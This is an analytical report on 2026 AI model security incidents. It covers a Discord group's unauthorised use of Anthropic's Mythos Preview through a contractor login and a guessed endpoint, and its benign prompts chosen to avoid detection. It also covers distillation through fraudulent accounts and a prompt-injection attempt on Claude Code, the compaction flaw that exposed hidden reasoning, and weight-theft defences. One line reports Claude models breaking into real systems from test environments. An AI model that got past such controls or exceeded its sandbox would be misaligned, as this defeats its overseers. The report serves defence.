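These claims come from the developer, but they have some outside support. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla said it had used the model to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that in testing the model completed a 32-step simulated attack that would normally take professionals days.

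Anthropic had accidentally revealed the model's existence before outsiders gained use of it in April. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributes the leak of a draft blog post describing the model to human error and a misconfigured publishing system.

### What Bloomberg reported

On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day it launched. The story relied on documents and one person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal.

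An extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* describes how the group gained access. Bloomberg's source had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use models and software for that work. The group belonged to a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models, partly by running bots that search public websites for details developers have left exposed. The group guessed Mythos Preview's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models.

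The source said that a breach at Mercor, a startup that supplies AI developers with people to help train their models, had revealed this format. Attackers had reached Mercor through the LiteLLM gateway, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Mercor then faced class actions over exposed personal information, and Meta paused its contracts with the company.

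The Mercor breach apparently contributed to the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview only by revealing a naming pattern. According to the source, the working login came from the contract job. Bloomberg withheld the name of the company that provided the login, so there is no public evidence that it was Mercor.

The source said the group wanted to play with new models and had no interest in causing damage. To try to escape Anthropic's notice, its members had avoided prompts about hacking and asked for things like simple websites. That choice suggests they knew they did not have permission. The source also said the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

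Weatherbed (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s most dangerous AI model just fell into the wrong hands* that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. A live demonstration is much better evidence than the screenshots Pliny posted of Fable 5, because a reporter can watch the system respond. It shows that the group probably had access in April, but not when that access began or what members had done with it before.

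### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the activity affected its own systems or went beyond the vendor's environment. All other details come from the group or from unnamed sources.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic was investigating a report of access through a vendor environment | Anthropic |
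| No evidence of any effect on Anthropic's own systems | Anthropic |
| The group could use Mythos Preview | Bloomberg's source, with documents, screenshots and a live demonstration |
| Access began on April 7 | Bloomberg's source |
| The group combined a contractor's access with a guess based on the Mercor breach | Bloomberg's source |
| Nobody in the group used the model for hacking | Bloomberg's source |
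| The group could also use other unreleased models | Bloomberg's source |

Dozens of articles repeated the story, but few added anything. AFP obtained the same statement from Anthropic, and Daily Sabah published it in *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* cites people familiar with the matter who said the activity took place on an external development platform, not on the production API that customers use. Their account fits Anthropic's statement, though they are also unnamed.

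Bloomberg's source was well placed to know what had happened but had reasons to slant the account. The source feared reprisal, which was a reason to make the group's activity seem harmless, and as a member of a group that looks for secret models, may have been tempted to exaggerate how many it had found. The claim about other models therefore needs particular caution. If true, it would be the most serious part of the story, because the weakness would not be limited to one hurried launch. Anthropic's statement did not address the claim.

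Some commentators went beyond the evidence. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez, without offering evidence, that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too. By June, American officials suspected that a China-linked group had reached Mythos, but nothing public connects that suspicion to the Discord group. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline, the users "leaked" the model, which could suggest that they had copied its weights, but none of the reports describes this. The group sent requests to a model that others were running, so Anthropic could still cut off its access.

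### Who noticed, and when the access ended

The public learned of the access from a journalist, two weeks after it reportedly began. Anthropic has not said whether it already knew. In its statement, it referred to investigating "a report", which suggests that it learned of the access from Bloomberg, but it might have used the same words if it had noticed earlier.

The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. This makes it less likely that the company had already detected the breach, since the obvious response would have been to revoke the contractor's login. Investigators sometimes leave an intruder in place to learn more, but that seems a poor choice for a model the company considered too dangerous to release.

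It is unclear when the access ended. VKTR wrote in April that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had removed the group's access, or whether anyone had used the model's hacking abilities. The company does not appear to have published any findings since.

Anthropic could probably have answered the last question. Developers usually keep API records for about 30 days, and two weeks is well within that period, so Anthropic or the vendor should have been able to read the group's prompts, unless the vendor's arrangement left no records. Confirmation that the group had only built websites would have been reassuring. Anthropic may have stayed silent because of confidentiality towards the vendor or a possible legal case against the contractor, but it has not given either reason.

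Anthropic was much more open about another failure involving an outside partner, which it began disclosing in July 2026. Claude models had broken into real systems from test environments that were wrongly connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases, and reports that its first search missed one. A much shorter account of this kind would have answered most of the questions about Mythos Preview.

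### A valid login and permission to use the model

*Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, noted that the group had relied on ordinary, well-known techniques. The relevant controls are also ordinary. The most important is authorisation, which checks whether the person identified by a login may use the particular model they request. With that check in place, someone who guesses a restricted model's address without permission to use it gets an error message.

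Two explanations fit the public account. The vendor may have had no permission to use Mythos Preview, and some system failed to check whether the contractor's login covered it. Alternatively, the vendor may have had permission because Anthropic wanted the model evaluated, and the contractor used it outside the assigned work and let others in. The need to guess the address suggests a missing check, but a worker at an authorised vendor might also have had to guess it if their job involved other models.

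The Next Web calls the incident a vendor security failure as much as a failure to govern the model. Who is more to blame depends on which explanation is right. If the login should never have given access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic probably bears most of the responsibility. Even when requests pass through a vendor's platform, Anthropic or its cloud host presumably controls the computers that run the model, and a check on those computers would work however careless the vendor was.

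#### Unguessable addresses

*Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) lists unpredictable addresses among other protections. They would have stopped this guess. But every authorised user's software has to contain the address, so it ends up in configuration files, logs and shared code, and this group specialised in searching public sites for such things. Once the address leaks, anyone who has it can use it, and it does not show who passed it on. An unpredictable address is therefore a reasonable extra precaution but a poor substitute for checking permission.

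#### Credentials tied to a person and a device

Underhill also recommends phishing-resistant logins and giving workers access only when a task requires it. A developer could go further and tie each login to a physical security key or an approved computer, which would make it much harder for a contractor to share a login with people on Discord.

It would not stop a contractor from typing in a friend's prompts and sending back the answers. But each request would carry the contractor's name, which should deter anyone who wants to keep working in the industry. Short-lived credentials would also help by limiting access after a job ends. It is unclear from the public account whether the contractor in this case was still doing the work that the access was granted for.

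#### Separate environments for contractors

A vendor that evaluates one model does not need access to every other model. If the group really could use many unreleased models, the environment was probably too broad. Anthropic could give each vendor a separate environment that contains only the models for its current job.

Separation cannot remove the risk completely, because developers hire many of these vendors to test unreleased models. Evaluators may also need versions with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the models in its cybersecurity tests intentionally ran without the usual hacking safeguards. A stolen evaluator login can therefore be more dangerous than a stolen customer key. It is not public whether the Discord group's version of Mythos Preview had safeguards.

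#### Review of who uses the model

The group tried to hide by asking the model to build websites, which a classifier designed to detect hacking would not flag. These requests also suited this particular login, because an evaluator might well ask a model to build a website to test its programming.

However, the developer of a restricted model knows who is supposed to be using it, which makes unauthorised use easier to detect. In the espionage campaign run through Claude Code, Anthropic had to find a few malicious accounts among an enormous number of legitimate ones. With Mythos Preview, it had a list of about 50 approved organisations. Any request from an account that did not belong to one of them, or to Anthropic's own staff and testers, should have raised an alarm, whatever the prompt said, and there would have been few enough false positives for people to review.

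If the vendor was on the list, detection would have been harder. Reviewers would have needed to notice an unfamiliar device, use at odd hours, or a worker running a model that was not part of their assignment. The vendor knows its workers' assignments and the developer has the model's logs, so the two companies would have had to compare records.

### More partners and more logins

Lindner thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. A calculation supports his view. If 3,000 people have access and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing it improperly during a year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. With 12,000 people, it rises to about 70%.

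Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported on June 2, six weeks after Bloomberg's story, that Anthropic had expanded the programme by about that factor. The new partners could help repair many more flaws, so the expansion may well have been worth the risk. But it made controls on individual users more important, and Anthropic does not appear to have said whether it changed those controls because of the April incident.

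Much of the later argument about Mythos was about which organisations should be on the list. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) points out that CISA, the American agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, had no access while the Discord group did. After Mythos 5 was suspended in June, the US government approved a set of American organisations before others could regain access. Vetting organisations can keep out a hostile company, but it does little to stop a worker at an approved company or vendor from sharing access with friends.

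*Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic later introduced its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. These would also fit this case poorly, because their warnings go to the customer's own staff, and Anthropic needs to see them too when the suspect works for a vendor.

OpenAI faces a similar problem. It introduced a restricted hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week after Mythos Preview, according to Tech Brew. The article does not cover how OpenAI verifies the model's users or supervises its own vendors. OpenAI has also given outside testers, including the UK's AISI, versions of its models without the usual refusals. Such testers can find weaknesses that the company would otherwise miss, but their logins need at least as much protection as customers' logins.

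## Copying a model through fraudulent accounts

The Discord group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview apparently wanted to try a new model. A rival developer may instead want a model's answers in bulk to train its own model, a practice called distillation. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all accused Chinese companies of doing this without permission.

### How distillation works

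Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. They send the teacher many prompts, save the answers, and train the student to predict each answer one token at a time. If the teacher answers prompt *x* with the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The loss is low when the student would probably have written the same answer. After enough examples, the student tends to handle new prompts of the same kind as the teacher would. None of this requires access to the teacher's weights.

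A fairly small set of one model's answers can help train another. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an existing Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. But distillation can't copy everything a leading model can do, and the developer of the new model still needs a lot of computing power.

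Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before it answers, are especially valuable. If the teacher solves a hard puzzle whose answer is 42, the answer alone gives the student two digits to imitate and no method for reaching them. The trace might run to thousands of tokens and include a mistake and how the teacher detected it, all of which the student can learn from.

A teacher model can also grade the student model's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. This requires many tasks and a reliable grader, and a frontier model can provide both.

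Distillation is not itself illegal, and developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The alleged breach is in how the Chinese companies obtained the answers. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese laboratory would normally have to hide its identity to use it.

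### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic cites for the company's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that it traced to specific researchers |
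| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

All of these figures come from Anthropic. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

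MiniMax accounts for almost 80% of the exchanges, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are still about 14 times the number of examples in the Shanghai dataset. In some of them, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, which would produce a substitute for the hidden trace.

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account on average. A programmer working with an AI agent could plausibly reach that in a week or two, so the total on one account would not look suspicious. Limits on individual accounts would not have helped much. If Anthropic had capped every account at 100 exchanges a day, the 24,000 accounts could still have sent 2.4 million a day and finished within a week. A cap of ten a day would have extended the work to about 67 days, but it would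 also have made Claude useless for most programming.

Usage varied widely around that average, however. Anthropic writes that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so those accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, and some might have stood out individually.

The laboratories reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access and spread the traffic over Anthropic's API and third-party cloud platforms. When Anthropic bans one account, the service replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation prompts with requests from unrelated customers. Unlike the business that Microsoft accused Storm-2139 of running, these services do not leave a customer with an unexpected bill for a stolen key, so only the developer or a cloud host is likely to notice them.

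### Linking accounts and naming the company behind them

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might send something similar. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, as if one program were distributing the work among them.

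Investigators need several such signals because a large customer base produces many coincidences. A developer with a million customer accounts has about 500 billion possible pairs of accounts. If an unrelated pair has a 1 in 100,000 chance of sharing some feature, that feature will produce about 5 million false links. Requiring two independent features of this kind reduces the expected number of false links to about 50.

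In practice, the features used to link accounts are often not independent. Students on the same course may use the same university network, pay from the same budget and send nearly identical prompts on the night before a deadline. A system that links accounts would flag them as very suspicious, so a person should check what a group is doing before anyone bans it.

Linking accounts shows that someone is coordinating them, but not who that is. Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Metadata that leads to particular researchers would be strong evidence, although an employee might have used a proxy service for private work. The match with MiniMax's product plans is weaker evidence by itself, since many companies were developing coding models at the time.

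Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. This suggests an organised effort to copy the best model available, though any well-run distillation campaign could behave the same way.

Anthropic did not publish the metadata, so outsiders can't check its conclusions. It also has an interest in the result, because it competes with these companies and uses the findings to argue for chip export controls it already supported.

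### Larger campaigns after February

In February, Anthropic said it had built classifiers for distillation traffic and tools for finding coordinated accounts. It had also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often used to open fraudulent accounts.

These measures do not seem to have stopped the copying. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports Anthropic's claim that operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories, including Xiaomi's, of copying. According to ThePrint, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over nine times the February total for all three companies.

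The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so they can't be added together. Better detection could explain part of the increase, since Anthropic can count only the traffic it finds. Even so, a very large campaign continued for months after the new defences were in place.

ThePrint reports that the Alibaba traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. If about 3,500 were active that day, each averaged roughly 860 exchanges, more than the average account in the February cases sent in total. A daily limit on each account would have caught some of this traffic, so such limits are still worth having, because they force a distiller to obtain and manage more accounts.

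### The American advisory and the Chinese replies

The US government first made the accusation at a high level in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo about it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on large-scale distillation that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

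The advisory lists the models that several of the companies allegedly copied. It also describes a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and premium subscriptions that companies bought in bulk and shared among teams of developers. MiniMax allegedly used prompt injection to try to make Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product.

This detail makes the accusations more specific, but the advisory's section on attribution includes no logs or documents that readers can check. Some of the material also isn't independent of Anthropic. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory includes MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and refers to industry disclosures about proxy networks. In February, Anthropic had published the same claim about MiniMax and a similar one about proxies.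 SecureWorld also notes that the agencies infer the Chinese government's awareness without presenting direct evidence of it.

The agencies write that DeepSeek copied models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek first released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't say so. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI offers for free download under a permissive licence, so using its outputs would not normally require a false account.

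The agencies make a stronger case when they criticise DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million. If DeepSeek relied on another company's answers, that figure leaves out much of the cost of producing them. But the agencies offer no estimate of their own.

*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to self-reliance, and that the ministry urged the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Chen and Li (2026) report in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened to retaliate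 if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

The charge of a double standard is a fair reply to anyone who treats all distillation as theft, but it does not answer the narrower allegation about false accounts. Many Chinese models are free to download under licences that permit distillation, so an American company can distil them without deceiving anyone. Chinese officials took a slightly softer line in private. According to the Reuters investigation in AsiaOne, they said at talks in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments.

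### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The billions of tokens from American models described in the advisory could supply only a small part of the general text used to train a frontier model, which usually runs to trillions of tokens. Developers teach the model particular skills in later stages, which need far less data but depend much more on the quality of each example. A few billion tokens of good reasoning and programming could therefore make a large difference to how well a model performs on the tasks that customers and benchmarks measure.

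To settle the dispute, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the results. Only the Chinese companies have the data to do this. Until one of them does, both "the main reason" and the foreign ministry's suggestion that the progress is entirely home-grown are too strong. The Chinese papers that Reuters reviewed openly describe training on American models' outputs. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

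### Hidden reasoning and the compaction flaw

Leading developers now hide their models' raw reasoning, partly to stop rivals from training on it. But a model may need its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. Instead of storing that reasoning, the developer can send it in encrypted form to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. The customer can't read it, but the developer's servers have to decrypt it for the model to use. Anyone who gets the model to repeat the decrypted text can therefore obtain the reasoning without breaking the encryption.

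OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes a real attempt to extract this reasoning. The earliest activity OpenAI observed was in the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models' interactions and did not break into a database or reach stored user conversations. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports a total of 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts. The average of four requests per account is too low for any sensible usage limit to catch.

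OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this.

In August, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* showed that an attacker could use a weaker model to expose a stronger one's reasoning, because different models from the same provider accepted one another's encrypted reasoning traces. OpenAI and other developers blocked this method soon afterwards.

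The security firm Xint then found a way round OpenAI's fix, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Let Researchers Bypass Hidden Reasoning Protections* (2026). Xint used compaction, a feature in which a model condenses a long conversation into a smaller encrypted item so that work can continue. The researchers got the protected reasoning into the condensed item, which other OpenAI models could read and reproduce as plain text. OpenAI's August check covered only reasoning that moved directly from one model to another, so it did not stop compaction, in which the same model produced and condensed the reasoning.

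Xint tested GPT-5.6 Sol on puzzles its researchers had written, and did not claim to have reached other users' reasoning. It could not prove that the text matched the original trace word for word. Two models reproduced the same text, which makes copying errors unlikely, but the compaction step might have reworded it. A close paraphrase would probably be nearly as useful to someone distilling the model.

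OpenAI confirmed the problem, fixed it on its servers on October 23 and paid Xint $6,000. The flaw became public within days. According to Xint, OpenAI did not disclose the fix, which is consistent with the company's usual practice for flaws that require no action from customers. The Hacker News does not give the date of Xint's report, so it is unclear how long the repair took. It is also unknown whether anyone else used the method first. Xint did not test the newer GPT-6 Astra.

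Xint argues that any step on the server could leak reasoning if it reads the decrypted trace and follows a user's instructions. If this is right, OpenAI will have to check every new feature that handles traces. Keeping user instructions out of the steps that read traces would be a more lasting fix, but users may want to tell the compaction feature which parts of a conversation to keep.

### Countermeasures and their cost to honest users

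Stricter identity checks make fraudulent accounts more expensive to open. They mostly inconvenience students, small start-ups and independent security researchers, because people abused the programmes meant for these groups. A proxy service can get around the checks by paying real people to open accounts, and a verified company can share its subscriptions with others. Checks therefore work best when a developer also monitors accounts after registration. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately and for subscriptions that carry far more traffic than one person could produce.

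Hiding a model's reasoning protects the most valuable training data, but someone copying the model can still train on its final answers. Developers can show users a summary of the reasoning instead, which helps them follow the argument but may leave out the step where the reasoning went wrong. Users lose evidence that would help a programmer find out why an agent deleted a file, or a researcher study whether a model reasons honestly.

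Filters that protect a model's reasoning can also block harmless work. The software developer Armin Ronacher wrote a blog post about how models reason and couldn't get GPT-5.6 Terra to proofread it, because the text triggered safety checks. This is a single anecdote, but it is the kind of mistake to expect from a filter that screens for discussion of reasoning.

The most contentious advice in the September advisory is to alter the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them. Possible changes listed by SecureWorld include shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, or a different style. The agencies advise secrecy because a distiller who knew about the changes would move to another account, but they want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about them.

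How much harm this does depends on how often the developer suspects the wrong people. Suppose 5,000 of a million accounts belong to distillers, and a detector finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest:

- distillers flagged: 0.9 × 5,000 = 4,500
- honest customers flagged: 0.005 × 995,000 = 4,975

More than half of the people receiving altered answers would be honest customers. They could complain if their accounts were suspended, but if they receive shallower answers, they may just make worse decisions.

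Secrecy may also work poorly against its intended targets. The agencies write that the Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. An ordinary customer, who has no such checks, is less likely to notice. Varying the style of a correct answer or the steps leading to it seems acceptable, since a wrongly flagged customer still gets a good answer. Deliberately making answers worse without telling the customer is much harder to justify, especially when the developer could ask for proof of identity or slow the account down.

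Sharing signals between companies would help against proxy networks that spread their traffic across several developers. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. The advisory recommends much more sharing, including by API aggregators, but as SecureWorld notes, the advisory does not specify who would organise it or how the law would protect participating companies.

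Developers could share network addresses and patterns of payment or timing without sharing anyone's prompts, which would limit the loss of privacy. But if one developer wrongly flagged a customer, such as a university department, the others could block it too, leaving it with no obvious place to appeal. Each entry on a shared list would need an expiry date, a record of who added it and why, and a way for customers to challenge it.

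## Theft and replacement of model weights

Someone who copies Claude's weights gets the model itself, whereas a company that trains on Claude's answers gets an imitation, using accounts that Anthropic can close. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains that a thief with the weights would need only the architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computers to run the model. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

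The remedies developers used in other breaches would not work against stolen weights. Anthropic could ban the accounts behind the espionage campaign, and OpenAI could repair ChatGPT, because their models ran on machines they controlled. A stolen copy runs on the thief's machines, without the developer's classifiers, and the thief can train or edit out its refusals. The developer cannot get the copy back, but it can still find out how the thief got in, replace its keys and warn the likely victims of the stolen model.

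### The LLaMA leak of 2023

In late February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters (individual weights). It offered the files to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted the files or helped people download them, but the requests could not remove copies from private computers.

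In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before releasing the model. The next month Meta published a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

The LLaMA leak is good evidence that a developer cannot recall weights once they are public. It is much weaker evidence about the harm a leak can do, because LLaMA was far less capable than a model like Claude Mythos Preview, and Meta evidently thought it safe to give away a better model five months later. The leak also didn't require anyone to break into Meta's systems, since the company had already sent the files to many outsiders.

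RAND counted one leak, "and arguably two", of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The other case it cites involved a model from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024 and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

### Whether anyone has stolen a leading closed model

As of early December 2026, no leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a closed model's weights, meaning weights it does not share with outsiders. VentureBeat reports that in May 2026 OpenAI confirmed a different theft, in which attackers compromised two employees' devices and took credentials from its internal code repositories. OpenAI could revoke the credentials, which might otherwise help a thief reach the weights.

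Thieves may also want the methods a developer uses to build its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes how this knowledge is spread across source code, documents, messages, experiments and people's memories. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. Unlike stolen weights, which can be used at once, a stolen training method requires data and a great deal of computing power. But the method could help a rival build its next several models, so it may be worth more than weights to a well-funded company or government.

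A theft of weights could easily go unnoticed. Copying a file leaves the original in place and, unlike the owner of a stolen API key, the developer receives no unexpected bill. The evidence would mostly be in records of who opened the files and how much data left the network, and an intruder with enough access might alter those records. A government that stole a model for its own use would have a strong reason to keep the copy hidden.

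Dragos found long intrusions that three model-hosting companies had missed. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that, in the largest breach, the provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before a model ran. The thief was therefore copying traffic as it arrived, so a check on the model itself would have found nothing wrong.

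A developer that did discover a theft might also keep quiet about it. Disclosure could alarm customers and investors or interfere with an investigation, though some laws now require developers to tell the authorities about certain incidents. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. The intruder had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI had told its employees and board but not the public or the FBI.

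The lack of a confirmed theft is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a leading closed model has been stolen, and a 30% chance that such a theft would have become public by now. Hearing of none should lower their estimate of the chance of theft only from 20% to about 15%, since (0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.15.

### How long the weights take to leave

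Weights are very large files, which helps the defender because they can take a long time to transfer. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second would take about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, it would take about 185 days.

| Model | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
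|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters, two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| The same model compressed to half a byte each | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| Largest LLaMA model, two bytes each | 0.13 terabytes | 17 minutes | 12 days |

A thief could finish a 4.4-hour transfer overnight. If the transfer took 185 days, a security team that checked its traffic daily would have 185 chances to notice it, and the developer might replace the model before the thief had copied all of it.

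The second row is realistic because developers and hobbyists often compress weights this way, with some loss of quality. The file leaked from Mistral's customer was compressed. The calculation does not cover a thief who uses several connections at once, or an insider who copies the weights onto a pocket-sized drive, where internet speed is irrelevant.

That last possibility makes limits on outgoing data hard to apply to a busy service. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens per second, enough for about 600 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens per second each. A popular model would need many such connections. If a developer ran 1,000 machines and limited each to 1 megabit per second, an attacker who controlled them all could again take the weights in 4.4 hours.

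A developer therefore needs to limit the total amount of data that leaves its systems, and preferably to check that outgoing traffic matches the text its customers asked for. Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would not stop a thief and would severely disrupt legitimate use. The first group is probably right about the machines that store the weights, which rarely need to send much data out. The objection is stronger for the machines that serve customers.

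When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had begun limiting outgoing traffic from the places where it keeps model weights, so that such large files would be harder to steal. It also said it required two people to approve access to the weights.

### Fewer people, two approvals and protected hardware

The simplest defence is to give fewer people access to the weights. Suppose each employee with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of stealing the weights or losing control of their login. The chance of at least one compromise in a year is then about 39% with 500 such employees and about 2% with 20.

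Under two-person approval, an employee can open the weights only if a colleague agrees, so a thief has to compromise both. In the same example, this lowers the risk of theft from 39% to about 9% with 500 employees, and from 2% to about 0.02% with 20. Two-person approval and limiting the number of employees with access work much better together than separately, because a large staff gives the thief many possible pairs to compromise.

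These figures hold only if compromises are independent. An intelligence agency could recruit two people on the same team, and a colleague who approves every request without reading it adds no protection. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate and armed break-ins among the ways to steal a model.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. As a compromise, RAND proposes letting researchers work with the weights only through restricted software. The software for customers, for example, would accept text and return text. Security staff would have to review such tools carefully, because even a tool that reveals one weight at a time can eventually reveal them all.

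Restricted software protects only the copies of the weights behind it, and a thief would go for the least protected copy. In her FAR.AI talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

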